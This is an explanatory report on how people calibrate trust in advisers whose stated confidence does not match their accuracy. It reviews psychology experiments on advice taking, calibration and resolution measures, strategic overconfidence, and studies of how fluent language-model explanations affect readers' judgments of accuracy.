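# Calibrating human trust in advisers whose confidence does not track their accuracy

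## What does it mean for confidence to track accuracy?

Trust calibration means matching a decision-maker's reliance on an adviser to the quality of the adviser's answers. The decision-maker is the person who receives an answer and chooses whether to use it. The adviser may be a doctor, a colleague, a weather forecaster or an AI system. Decision-makers can seldom check an answer on the spot, so they look for signs that it is right. One of the most convenient signs is stated confidence, which is how sure the adviser claims to be or sounds, whether in numbers ("90% sure") or in words ("definitely"). Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser is more accurate.

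The heuristic serves people well as long as advisers are more confident when they are right, but many are only slightly more confident, or no more confident at all. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes overconfidence as the typical finding when researchers compare people's probability judgments with their results. The problem can be worse with chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, which makes the errors hard to spot.

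### The judge–adviser experiment

Psychologists who study advice and computer scientists who study reliance on AI use much the same experiment. A participant answers a question alone. The experimenter then shows the participant an adviser's answer and, in many versions, the adviser's stated confidence. The participant then gives a final answer, which may be the original one, the adviser's, or something in between. Researchers call this setup a judge–adviser system, with the participant as the "judge". Asking for an answer before giving the advice takes extra time, but without that first answer researchers can't tell whether the advice changed anything.

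Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, ran an experiment with 89 participants. In each round, participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, drew a line to show the direction in which some of the dots were drifting together, and gave the probability that their line was accurate. They then saw an artificial adviser's line and confidence next to their own, drew a final line, and saw the correct one. Each participant met seven advisers, one at a time, for 54 rounds each. Two of the advisers matched the participant in accuracy and average confidence, and differed from each other only in whether their confidence rose and fell with their accuracy from round to round. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was about 0.7 for one and about zero for the other.

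Where answers are numbers, researchers measure the influence of advice by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final − first| / |advice − first|

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km and settles on 450 km. The person moved 50 km out of a possible 100, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates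 is usually more accurate than either one alone, so 50% is a sensible default. Most people move less than that, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

Because the formula uses absolute values, a person who retreats from 400 to 350 km on hearing "500" scores 0.5, the same as someone who moves to 450. Bailey and colleagues' version keeps the signs and would give −0.5 for the retreat. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that a mean weight can look like steady compromise even where people mix different strategies. If half the participants ignore the adviser and half adopt its answer, the mean is 0.5 even though nobody has compromised. A bigger limitation for this report is that the formula has no term for the true answer, so a move halfway towards a bad number scores the same as a move halfway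 towards a good one.

### Calibration and resolution

Confidence can track accuracy in two senses, and an adviser can succeed at either while failing at the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence. When a well-calibrated adviser states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Resolution, also called discrimination or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well stated confidence separates the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones.

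Fleming and Lau give formulas for both, taken from the literature on forecasting. Sort an adviser's N answers into groups by stated confidence. Group j holds nⱼ answers with stated confidence fⱼ, of which a share aⱼ is right, and the share right over all the answers is a. Then

calibration error C = (1/N) Σ nⱼ (fⱼ − aⱼ)²

resolution R = (1/N) Σ nⱼ (aⱼ − a)²

A low C is good and a high R is good. Suppose that four advisers each give 100 answers and each get 70 right.

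| Adviser | Stated confidence, with right answers | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.04 |
| Overconfident | 99% on 50 answers (45 right), 80% on 50 (25 right) | 0.049 | 0.04 |
| Random | 99% on 50 answers (35 right), 80% on 50 (35 right) | 0.047 | 0 |
| Constant | 95% on all 100 answers (70 right) | 0.063 | 0 |

The overconfident adviser claims too much at both levels, but its 99% answers are still right much more often than its 80% answers. A listener who has learned to recalibrate, reading "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 50%, gets everything the calibrated adviser offers. The random adviser uses each number as often as the overconfident adviser does and has the same overall accuracy, so its average overconfidence is also 19.5 percentage points. But its numbers don't help a listener tell which answers are more likely to be right,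 so the best the listener can do is read both as 70%.

The constant adviser always reports 95%, so reading that number as 70% corrects its calibration completely but leaves its resolution at zero. An adviser that said "70%" every time would be perfectly calibrated from the start and would still give no hint as to which 30 answers were wrong. Listeners face the same problem with any adviser whose tone never changes. A reversed adviser is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026) built one for an experiment in *Learning to Trust*. Its confidence is informative, but only to someone who takes higher confidence as a sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

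Another common measure of resolution is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the adviser came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.74 for both the calibrated and the overconfident adviser, and 0.5, the level of chance, for the random and the constant one. A reversed adviser, which tends to be more confident when it is wrong, scores below 0.5. R cannot show this direction because it is a sum of squares.

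A score that combines calibration and resolution can hide the difference between them. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasters, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It equals a(1 − a) + C − R, where a is the adviser's overall accuracy, C is its calibration error and R is its resolution. The overconfident adviser scores 0.219, slightly worse than the 0.21 of an adviser that says "70%" every time, but it is more useful to a listener who can recalibrate its stated confidence.

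Poor calibration is also usually easier to fix than poor resolution. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that standard statistical methods can often correct an AI system's calibration after training by passing its confidence through a fitted curve, while improving resolution typically requires changes to the system's design or training. They also showed, in a mathematical model and an experiment with 110 participants, that a less accurate AI adviser with better resolution can help people get more answers right than a more accurate one with worse resolution. This advantage disappears when people would only be guessing without help, because they should then always take the adviser's answer.

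Judging either property requires a record of many answers. An adviser who says "90% sure" and turns out to be wrong may still be perfectly calibrated. Fleming and Lau stress that resolution tends to rise when the task gets easier, so comparisons between advisers also need care. The four advisers above are comparable because each gets 70 answers right.

### General trust and discernment

Calibration and resolution describe the adviser. The decision-maker can err by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting right advice (under-reliance). Both are behaviours, as distinct from the feeling of trust. Ibrahim and colleagues note that trust and reliance are only loosely linked, since people also rely on a system to save time or effort. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments with AI advisers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people may report high trust in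 a system merely because it agrees with them.

General trust is how often a person follows an adviser over a run of answers, whether the adviser is right or wrong. Discernment is how much more often the person follows the adviser's right answers than its wrong ones. Someone who follows 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones has high general trust but no discernment.

The distinction has a close counterpart in signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. The hit rate H is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that the person follows. Then

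d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) = 0.84. The sensitivity d′ corresponds to discernment and is zero when a person follows right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion c corresponds to general trust, with the sign turned round: a negative c means that the person accepts advice readily, a positive c that the person tends to refuse it. In small experiments a participant may follow all the right answers or none of the wrong ones, which makes z infinite. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out, is to add half to the count of hits or false alarms and one to the total before dividing.

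Berger and colleagues applied these measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI adviser was right 77% of the time. When its advice conflicted with a person's own answer, people accepted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they also rejected too much advice given how accurate the AI was. In some datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the figures partly rest on inferences about who would have switched. They also may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot without already having an answer in mind.

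The restriction to conflicting answers affects who counts as over-reliant. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten score only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. Another ten use an older scheme, in which a person who starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it counts as over-reliant, although the advice changed nothing. Other common measures leave out correctness. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them: the agreement fraction, which is the share of final answers that match the adviser's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the adviser's answer. If an adviser gets 70 of 100 answers right, an agreement fraction of 70% could come from a person who follows every right answer and no wrong one, or from a person who follows 49 of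 the 70 right answers and 21 of the 30 wrong ones, which is 70% of each and shows no discernment.

A fall in over-reliance is just as ambiguous by itself. Suppose a group follows 80% of such an adviser's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and researchers try two corrections, say a warning and a training course.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | All answers followed | d′ | c |
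|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 71 of 100 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After the warning | 35 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 41 of 100 | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| After the course | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 62 of 100 | 1.68 | 0 |

The warning and the course both cut over-reliance from 50% to 20%, but only the course made people better at telling which answers are right. It doubled d′, the measure of this ability, and people still accepted as many right answers as before. The warning made people more doubtful of every answer, so they rejected half of the right ones. A study that reported only over-reliance would miss this difference.

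The difference between the rates at which a person follows right and wrong advice can change even when their discernment does not. If someone goes from following 90% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones to following 80% and 50%, the gap widens from 23 points to 30, but d′ stays at 0.84 because only the criterion has moved. This makes d′ the safer measure when general trust has changed a great deal, although it assumes that the evidence for right and for wrong advice follows two normal curves of equal width.

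Lower general trust may still be an improvement if the adviser is bad enough or its errors serious enough, but it is different from better discernment. A person can become more doubtful from one general fact about the adviser, such as its error rate. To become more discerning, they need something that differs between the right answers and the wrong ones. This can be the adviser's stated confidence, if it has any resolution, or else knowledge of the subject, a second source or a check. Any evaluation of a correction, such as feedback, warnings, training or hedged wording, should therefore distinguish its effect on general trust from its effect on discernment.

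## Do people take an adviser's confidence at face value?

People largely take an adviser's confidence at face value when they have nothing else to go on, but they do so much less once they can see how often the adviser is right. Psychologists reached this answer by debating two accounts. One says that people rely on the confidence heuristic, treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, even when an adviser's record gives them no reason to. The other, the calibration hypothesis, says that people assume confidence matches accuracy only until an adviser turns out to have been sure and wrong. If so, an error should reduce a confident adviser's credibility more than a hesitant one's.

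### The confidence heuristic

The term "confidence heuristic" has two origins, one of which is a 1995 game-theory analysis by Thomas and McFadyen. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains their analysis with two friends choosing a restaurant, only one of whom has heard reports of both places. If people speak with as much confidence as their information warrants, the less informed friend does well to defer to the one who sounds surer, and neither has to explain their reasons. Thomas and McFadyen proved that people who follow this rule reliably reach the best joint choice, provided that they want the same outcome and their stated confidence rises with the strength of what they know.

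Psychologists who had not seen that work then gave the same name to something they observed in the laboratory. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. They predicted the same direction for all 24 stocks and were right about 18, but the overconfident adviser was always 15 percentage points surer, saying "80%" where the other said "65%". Even after seeing how the stocks turned out, two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the research. The students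 also thought that this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they mistakenly believed that the adviser had made more correct predictions.

This is weaker evidence that people trust confidence blindly than it first seems. Both advisers were right equally often, so the students never had to choose between a more confident adviser and one who was right more often. The overconfident adviser also did better in one sense. In a simplified case, one adviser says "75%" about every stock, the other says "90%", and both are right on 18 out of 24. The "90%" forecast is closer to the outcome on those 18 stocks. It is further away on the other six, by enough to give the surer adviser the worse Brier score (0.21 against 0.19). Someone who counts which forecast was closer on each stock will prefer the overconfident adviser by 18 to 6, without assuming anything about how confidence relates to knowledge.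 Price and Stone acknowledged that students might have preferred the extreme judgments because those were easier to tell apart.

### What an error costs a confident witness

The calibration hypothesis comes from research on testimony. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. In half the versions the witness made a mistake, placing the thief's departure from the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) summarises the results. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither had made the mistake, but less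 credible when both had. An uncertain witness who had made the mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a sure witness who had made none.

About 12 students per version is a small sample, but a second experiment with 103 people produced the same reversal within individual participants. They read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not, and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. Although the mistake had nothing to do with the accident, participants took it as information about how far to trust the witness's confidence.

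That inference is sensible, because a mistake is stronger evidence of carelessness when the witness claimed to be more certain. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all witnesses are careful and half are careless. When they say they are sure, the careful ones are right 98% of the time and the careless ones 70%. Careless witnesses therefore make confident mistakes 15 times as often, so after one such mistake the chance that the witness is careful falls from 50% to about 6%. Suppose also that when they say they are unsure, careful witnesses are right 60% of the time and careless ones 50%. After a mistake made when unsure, the chance that the witness is careful falls only to 44%.

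In a follow-up, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) reconciled this with the confidence heuristic by arguing that people treat confidence as a valid cue when they have no other information, but override it when they learn how an informant's confidence relates to being right. The two accounts therefore predict the same behaviour towards an unknown adviser and differ only once a record is available. The ability to use the record this way may develop late. In the four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged five and six all judged informants by their confidence and by their accuracy, but only the adults discredited informants whose confidence and accuracy did not match.

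### Sure or unsure, right or wrong

The stock and courtroom experiments differ in too many ways to settle the dispute. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied confidence and accuracy separately within one task. They measured both how far people followed the advice and what they thought of the adviser.

Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They divided 100% among 14 ten-pound bands, from 90 to 230 pounds, according to how likely they thought each band was. An adviser then named one band and gave a confidence figure, and participants could revise their answer. The experimenters told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture and so had better information. Accurate answers earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

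Each participant met one of four fictional advisers. The adviser was either sure (85% to 100% confident, 95% on average) or unsure (25% to 35%, 30% on average), and was either right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five by two to four bands. Even 30% confidence is well above chance, since a blind guess among 14 bands would be right about 7% of the time.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the five photographs. They then saw five more without feedback, and the adviser gave only an estimate, which was always right. Participants relied more on advisers who had been right (average weight of advice .84) than on those who had been wrong (.54). Whether the adviser had been sure or unsure made no reliable difference (.67 and .71).

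In the second study, 377 participants each saw five photographs. After each answer, one group learned how accurate the adviser had been, a second group never did, and a third could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The average weights of advice were as follows:

| Feedback on the adviser | Sure adviser | Unsure adviser | Always right | Always wrong |
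|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | .72 | .63 | .82 | .53 |
| None | .93 | .60 | .77 | .79 |
| For sale | .77 | .54 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers more, and the difference in how much they followed sure and unsure advisers could have been due to chance. Without feedback, they moved 93% of the way towards a sure adviser and 60% of the way towards an unsure one, whether or not the adviser was right. They could hardly have taken accuracy into account, because the photographs contained no clue to it.

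These weights are high for research on advice. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018), students estimating the number of coins in a glass gave advice an average weight of 0.24 when they knew nothing about the adviser and 0.51 when the researchers described the adviser as trained. The full-body pictures probably explain much of why the weights here are higher. The gap between 0.93 and 0.60 therefore measures how much confidence affected people's use of advice when they already had good reason to follow the adviser.

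When participants had to pay for feedback, the adviser's confidence also affected whether they checked the advice. Given five chances to buy, they bought feedback 0.63 times on average if their adviser was sure and 1.58 times if the adviser was unsure. Only 35% of those with a sure adviser ever bought any, against 53% of those with an unsure one, and the adviser's actual accuracy made no difference. So people not only follow an overconfident adviser more, but are also less likely to find out that the advice is bad. Declining to buy was not necessarily a mistake at that price, because the feedback came after the final answer and could only help with later photographs. Participants who never bought feedback gave sure advisers a weight of .83 and unsure ones .42, whereas those who bought some gave them .67 and .68. Because participants chose whether to buy, the two groups may have differed from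 the start in how critical they were.

### Why ratings and behaviour came apart

Sah and colleagues also asked participants to rate their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Among advisers who were always wrong, participants with free feedback rated confident advisers less credible than unsure ones (2.23 versus 2.84 in the first study, and 2.39 versus 2.98 in the second). Being wrong reduced an adviser's influence, but the researchers detected no further reduction when the adviser had also been confident.

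A different mismatch between ratings and behaviour appeared when people got no feedback. They rated a confident adviser who was always right more cautiously (3.54) than when feedback had confirmed the accuracy (4.41), but they moved their estimates about as far towards the unproven adviser (.89) as towards the proven one (.84). Across all participants, ratings and behaviour were only loosely related, with a correlation of .44 in the first study and .20 in the second.

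Sah and colleagues suggest that people may not be aware of everything that sways them, and that credibility and influence may be different things. Another possibility is that participants were being consistent. When they rated an adviser, claiming 95% certainty while being wrong counted as a fault in its own right. When they decided how much weight to give the adviser's next estimate, previous errors of 20 to 40 pounds were reason enough to discount it, and the misplaced certainty added little. Sah and colleagues also raise a third possibility, which is noise. Only about 30 people in the free-feedback group met each adviser, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of overconfidence on behaviour.

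Even if ratings poorly predict how much people rely on an adviser, they still matter when people can choose whom to consult, as the students did in Price and Stone's experiments.

Those students favoured the overconfident adviser even though they saw the outcomes, but they had little reason to keep track. Sah and colleagues point out that the students made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned nothing for being accurate. The gap in confidence was also just 15 points, compared with 65 in the weight-guessing task, and the advisers' accuracy never differed. An adviser can probably get away with being somewhat too sure, especially if errors are no more frequent than a rival's, but not with being 95% sure and wrong five times out of five.

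Each adviser in the weight-guessing task was always right or always wrong, so participants could only learn how much to trust the adviser overall. Most real advisers fall between these cases, and the task could not test discernment, the ability to tell an adviser's right answers from the wrong ones. Discernment is harder than learning overall trust, even for people with feedback. Zonca and colleagues found that participants did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual decisions.

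### When the heuristic is reasonable

Trusting the surer person works well if Thomas and McFadyen's two conditions hold. Pulford and colleagues tested this with pairs of students who shared their winnings. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. One student in each pair had a composite picture that closely resembled the target, the other had a poor one, and neither could see the partner's picture. Both students earned 40p if they agreed on the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one and nothing if they disagreed. Students with the poor picture chose the right face 60% of the time after talking to their partner, compared with 7% for people in a pilot study who worked alone with the poor picture.

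The second experiment, with 82 students, used an easier task about the sizes of shapes. The better-informed student prevailed in 86% of trials and the other in 8%. In a third experiment, the effects were similar face to face and by instant messaging, which suggests that people can convey confidence through words alone. Partners could also describe their pictures to each other, and in the first experiment they did so at length, so confidence does not fully explain these results.

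How well confidence tracks accuracy outside such games depends heavily on the circumstances, and eyewitnesses are the most closely studied case. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) found correlations of .14 and .17 between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy, although they cite an earlier study of verbal learning in which the average correlation within a person was .48. Wixted and Wells (2017) are more favourable to witnesses, arguing that a witness who is highly confident at the first identification is usually right, provided that the police ran the line-up properly. With bad procedure, confidence that was informative at first can lose its value before it reaches the person who has to decide. An officer might show a witness a line-up made up entirely of suspects and then tell a hesitant witness that the choice was clearly correct. The witness is surer the next time anyone asks, and at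 trial the jury hears an honest, highly confident identification that may be wrong.

Confidence can mislead people even when they express it honestly and share an interest in the answer. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) describes experiments by Soll and Larrick in which pairs tried to identify their more accurate member. On average, the pairs were 74% certain that they had picked the right person, but they were right only half the time.

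### Advisers who gain by sounding sure

The heuristic's other weakness is that advisers can exploit it. Pulford and colleagues expect, for example, that a customer will be sceptical of a used-car dealer who confidently promises five more years from a car, because their interests so plainly differ. The conflict is less obvious with a consultant or a financial adviser, but they too may be paid when clients follow their advice, whether or not it turns out well.

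Radzevick and Moore (2011) set up an experimental market for advice in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*. The advisers were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Advisers who competed for customers exaggerated more than advisers who were each assigned a customer. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz and colleagues (2017) studied how advisers adjust their confidence from moment to moment. Their 120 participants saw a grid of black and white squares, whose proportions gave the exact probability that a coin was in a black or a white urn. They then advised a client who could choose between them and a rival. Participants systematically claimed more certainty than the grid justified, and they exaggerated more when the client was ignoring them.

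When an adviser grows more confident because a client has stopped listening, as in that last result, the confidence varies for reasons unrelated to the answer. This harms its resolution as well as its calibration, so recalibration cannot fully fix the problem.

It would be unwise to rely on sceptical listeners to make advisers honest about their doubts. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) reports four experiments and a survey of professional advisers. Advisers expressed more overconfidence than people making the same judgments in private, and continued to do so after the recipients of their advice had penalised them for it. They exaggerated deliberately, when they expected others to assess their competence and stood to gain from looking competent. Van Zant found no sign that they were deceiving themselves or sincerely trying to help. Other researchers see a larger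 role for good intentions. Woo cites work by Haran and colleagues (2022) in which advisers inflated their confidence more when they were keener to help and the decision was less uncertain.

### Later support and exceptions

Later research has mostly supported the idea that people trust confidence by default but penalize advisers whose confidence is misplaced. Woo's review includes experiments by Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in which calibrated, confident advisers had more influence than advisers who were merely confident, and by Vullioud and colleagues (2017), in which people were willing to punish advisers for unjustified confidence. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* adds that, when people know nothing about others' accuracy, others' confidence has the most influence on those who are unsure themselves. These people are also likely to be the least able to spot a mistake.

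The clearest exceptions come from subjects in which nobody can be certain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) asked people to evaluate advice about sports results and share prices. People did not object to advisers who gave a range of outcomes or called one result "more likely", and were more interested in consulting them again. An adviser who claims to be certain of next week's share price may well seem not to understand the market.

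Not everyone reasons this way. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seems highly certain. Price and Stone had found a hint of the opposite, as students who enjoy thinking were more inclined to prefer the overconfident adviser, so the role of personality remains open. The first paper also found that people take variation in an adviser's confidence as another sign of expertise. An adviser can look more expert by being less confident on average, as long as the confidence varies more from one prediction to the next. This is a reasonable cue, since an adviser who knows which questions are hard will be surer about some answers than others. But it is easy to fake, because confidence that changes at random can vary just as much.

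## Why are fluent and detailed answers believed when they are wrong?

Readers judge a text partly by how easy it is to read and how detailed it seems, and a wrong answer can be as readable and seem as detailed as a right one. Fluency is how easily people read and understand a text, whether or not it is true. It often comes with high stated confidence and a good argument, but each can occur without the others.

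An experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) included a fluent, confident explanation whose reasoning was wrong. The language model GPT-3.5 was asked what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a lighter one at rest and sticks to it. It correctly chose velocity, but in one version of its explanation it was "sure" of this because velocity is "conserved in collisions". Collisions actually conserve momentum, and the carts share a velocity because they are stuck together. A reader who knows some mechanics will notice the error, but other readers can judge the explanation only by its fluency and confidence.

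### How easy reading turns into belief

People judge a claim by its content and by how easy it is to take in. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that this ease may come from a coherent argument, which is a fair reason to believe the claim, or from something irrelevant, such as having met the claim before. People notice the ease more than its source, so either kind makes the claim seem right. Often the ease first makes the claim feel familiar. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, cite an experiment by Bacon (1979) in which people rated statements as truer if they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had.

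Most of the evidence comes from studies of repetition. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a classic experiment in which Hasher and colleagues (1977) asked participants to rate forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", from definitely false to definitely true. In a second session, participants rated twenty of them again, mixed with twenty new ones, and gave the repeated statements higher ratings. Begg and colleagues (1992) presented statements from a man and a woman and told participants that everything one of them said was false. Participants later judged even those statements true more often than new ones.

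The effect is reliable but modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pools 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimates it at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) cite earlier work in which the effect persisted after a month's delay and appeared even for statements that contradicted what people already knew.

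Repetition makes people more likely to believe a statement but no better at judging whether it is true. Reber and Unkelbach report a study in which 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, half of them false, after seeing half of the statements 30 minutes earlier. The students called 59% of the repeated statements true, and it made no difference whether a statement was actually true. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to separate the stages of judging a statement true or false. People read repeated statements faster and leaned towards "true" from the start. When the analysis included reading time, they also seemed to gather evidence for "true" more quickly.

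Evidence that a text's appearance has the same effect is weaker. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested 229 undergraduates with 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colours that were easy or harder to read on a white background. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easy ones slightly more often. Silva and colleagues put this difference at only 0.13 standard deviations, though they list other experiments on colour contrast with effects above 1 standard deviation.

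*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. Earlier researchers had thought that contrast would affect truth judgments more when an easy statement came as a surprise after several harder ones, but this made no difference. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published ones, the contrast effect looked less robust than psychologists had believed.

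Rhyme is a closer parallel to good prose because it changes the wording but not the meaning. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". These experiments used sayings and one-line trivia, which are very different from a chatbot's three paragraphs on a drug interaction. Polished writing plausibly makes such an answer more believable too, but the experiments did not test this.

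People may also be able to resist the effect of repetition by concentrating on accuracy. The title of a paper by Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, states that the effect is absent under that condition. This can't be a complete cure, because Hasher's participants rated every statement for truth in both sessions and still showed the effect.

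### Why detail looks like knowledge

A long, specific answer suggests that its author knows the subject, because people who know a subject can usually say more about it. Steyvers and colleagues cite research from the 1980s in which longer messages were more persuasive even when the extra length added no meaningful information. They also cite a recent study of academic peer review that found the same for padded reviews.

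People also infer one ability from another. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on this habit, which they call human generalization. For example, someone whose friend is fussy about grammar will expect the friend to be good at constructing sentences too. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models in much the same way. This is risky because a model that writes like an expert may not have an expert's knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues add that chatbots can also imitate the form of expert writing, with citations and a clear structure.

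### When ease is a good guide

Trusting what reads easily is not always a mistake. Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) p(true) / [p(fluent | true) p(true) + p(fluent | false) p(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already encountered. If encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false, the probability that a fluent statement is true equals p(true), the proportion of encountered statements that are true. A fluent statement is then more likely true than false as long as most of the statements the person encounters are true. They think this is usually so, because people generally try to say what they believe and reference works contain few errors.

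This justifies believing familiar statements in general, but it doesn't help people choose among them. In the simplified case, the chance that a fluent statement is true is exactly the share of true statements among those the person has met, so fluency does not raise the chance above that share. Fluency helps people tell true statements from false ones only if true statements are fluent more often. Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect this. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should meet the true version more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, and people find coherent material easier to process.

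Human authors arguably give readers a third reason to believe fluent answers, because people tend to write more clearly about what they understand. Suppose an expert gets 70% of answers right and explains 80% of the right ones fluently but only 40% of the wrong ones. A fluent answer from this expert is right 82% of the time and a halting one 44% of the time. Now suppose a chatbot also gets 70% right but writes fluently 99% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Its fluent answers are right 70% of the time, the same as its answers overall, so its fluency has no resolution and doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

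Training can change how readers interpret fluency. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on easy statements, and the clearly printed ones were always false. Afterwards, they judged clearly printed statements less likely to be true. Silva and colleagues found that this reversal was harder to produce when fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Such training would not help with the imaginary chatbot, which writes equally well whether it is right or wrong.

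### What a model "knows" and what its readers think

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information about accuracy is lost between a language model and its reader. UC Irvine (2025) described their paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as among the first to explore how such models communicate uncertainty. The main experiments had 301 participants in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

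For each question, the researchers first obtained the model's internal confidence, which users do not normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, relative to the other three. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". They then gave the model its chosen answer and asked it to write an explanation. Participants read 40 questions with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves.

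The table compares the model's confidence with the readers'. A lower calibration error is better. Steyvers and colleagues calculated it from absolute gaps instead of squared ones. A higher AUC is better, and 0.5 is chance. The last row is from the rewording analysis below.

| Confidence in the model's answers | Error: GPT-3.5 | Error: PaLM 2 | Error: GPT-4o | AUC: GPT-3.5 | AUC: PaLM 2 | AUC: GPT-4o |
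|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | .104 | .154 | .141 | .751 | .746 | .781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | .264 | .291 | .165 | .589 | .602 | .593 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | .150 | .225 | .111 | .694 | .652 | .689 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Readers of the ordinary explanations did only a little better than chance, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

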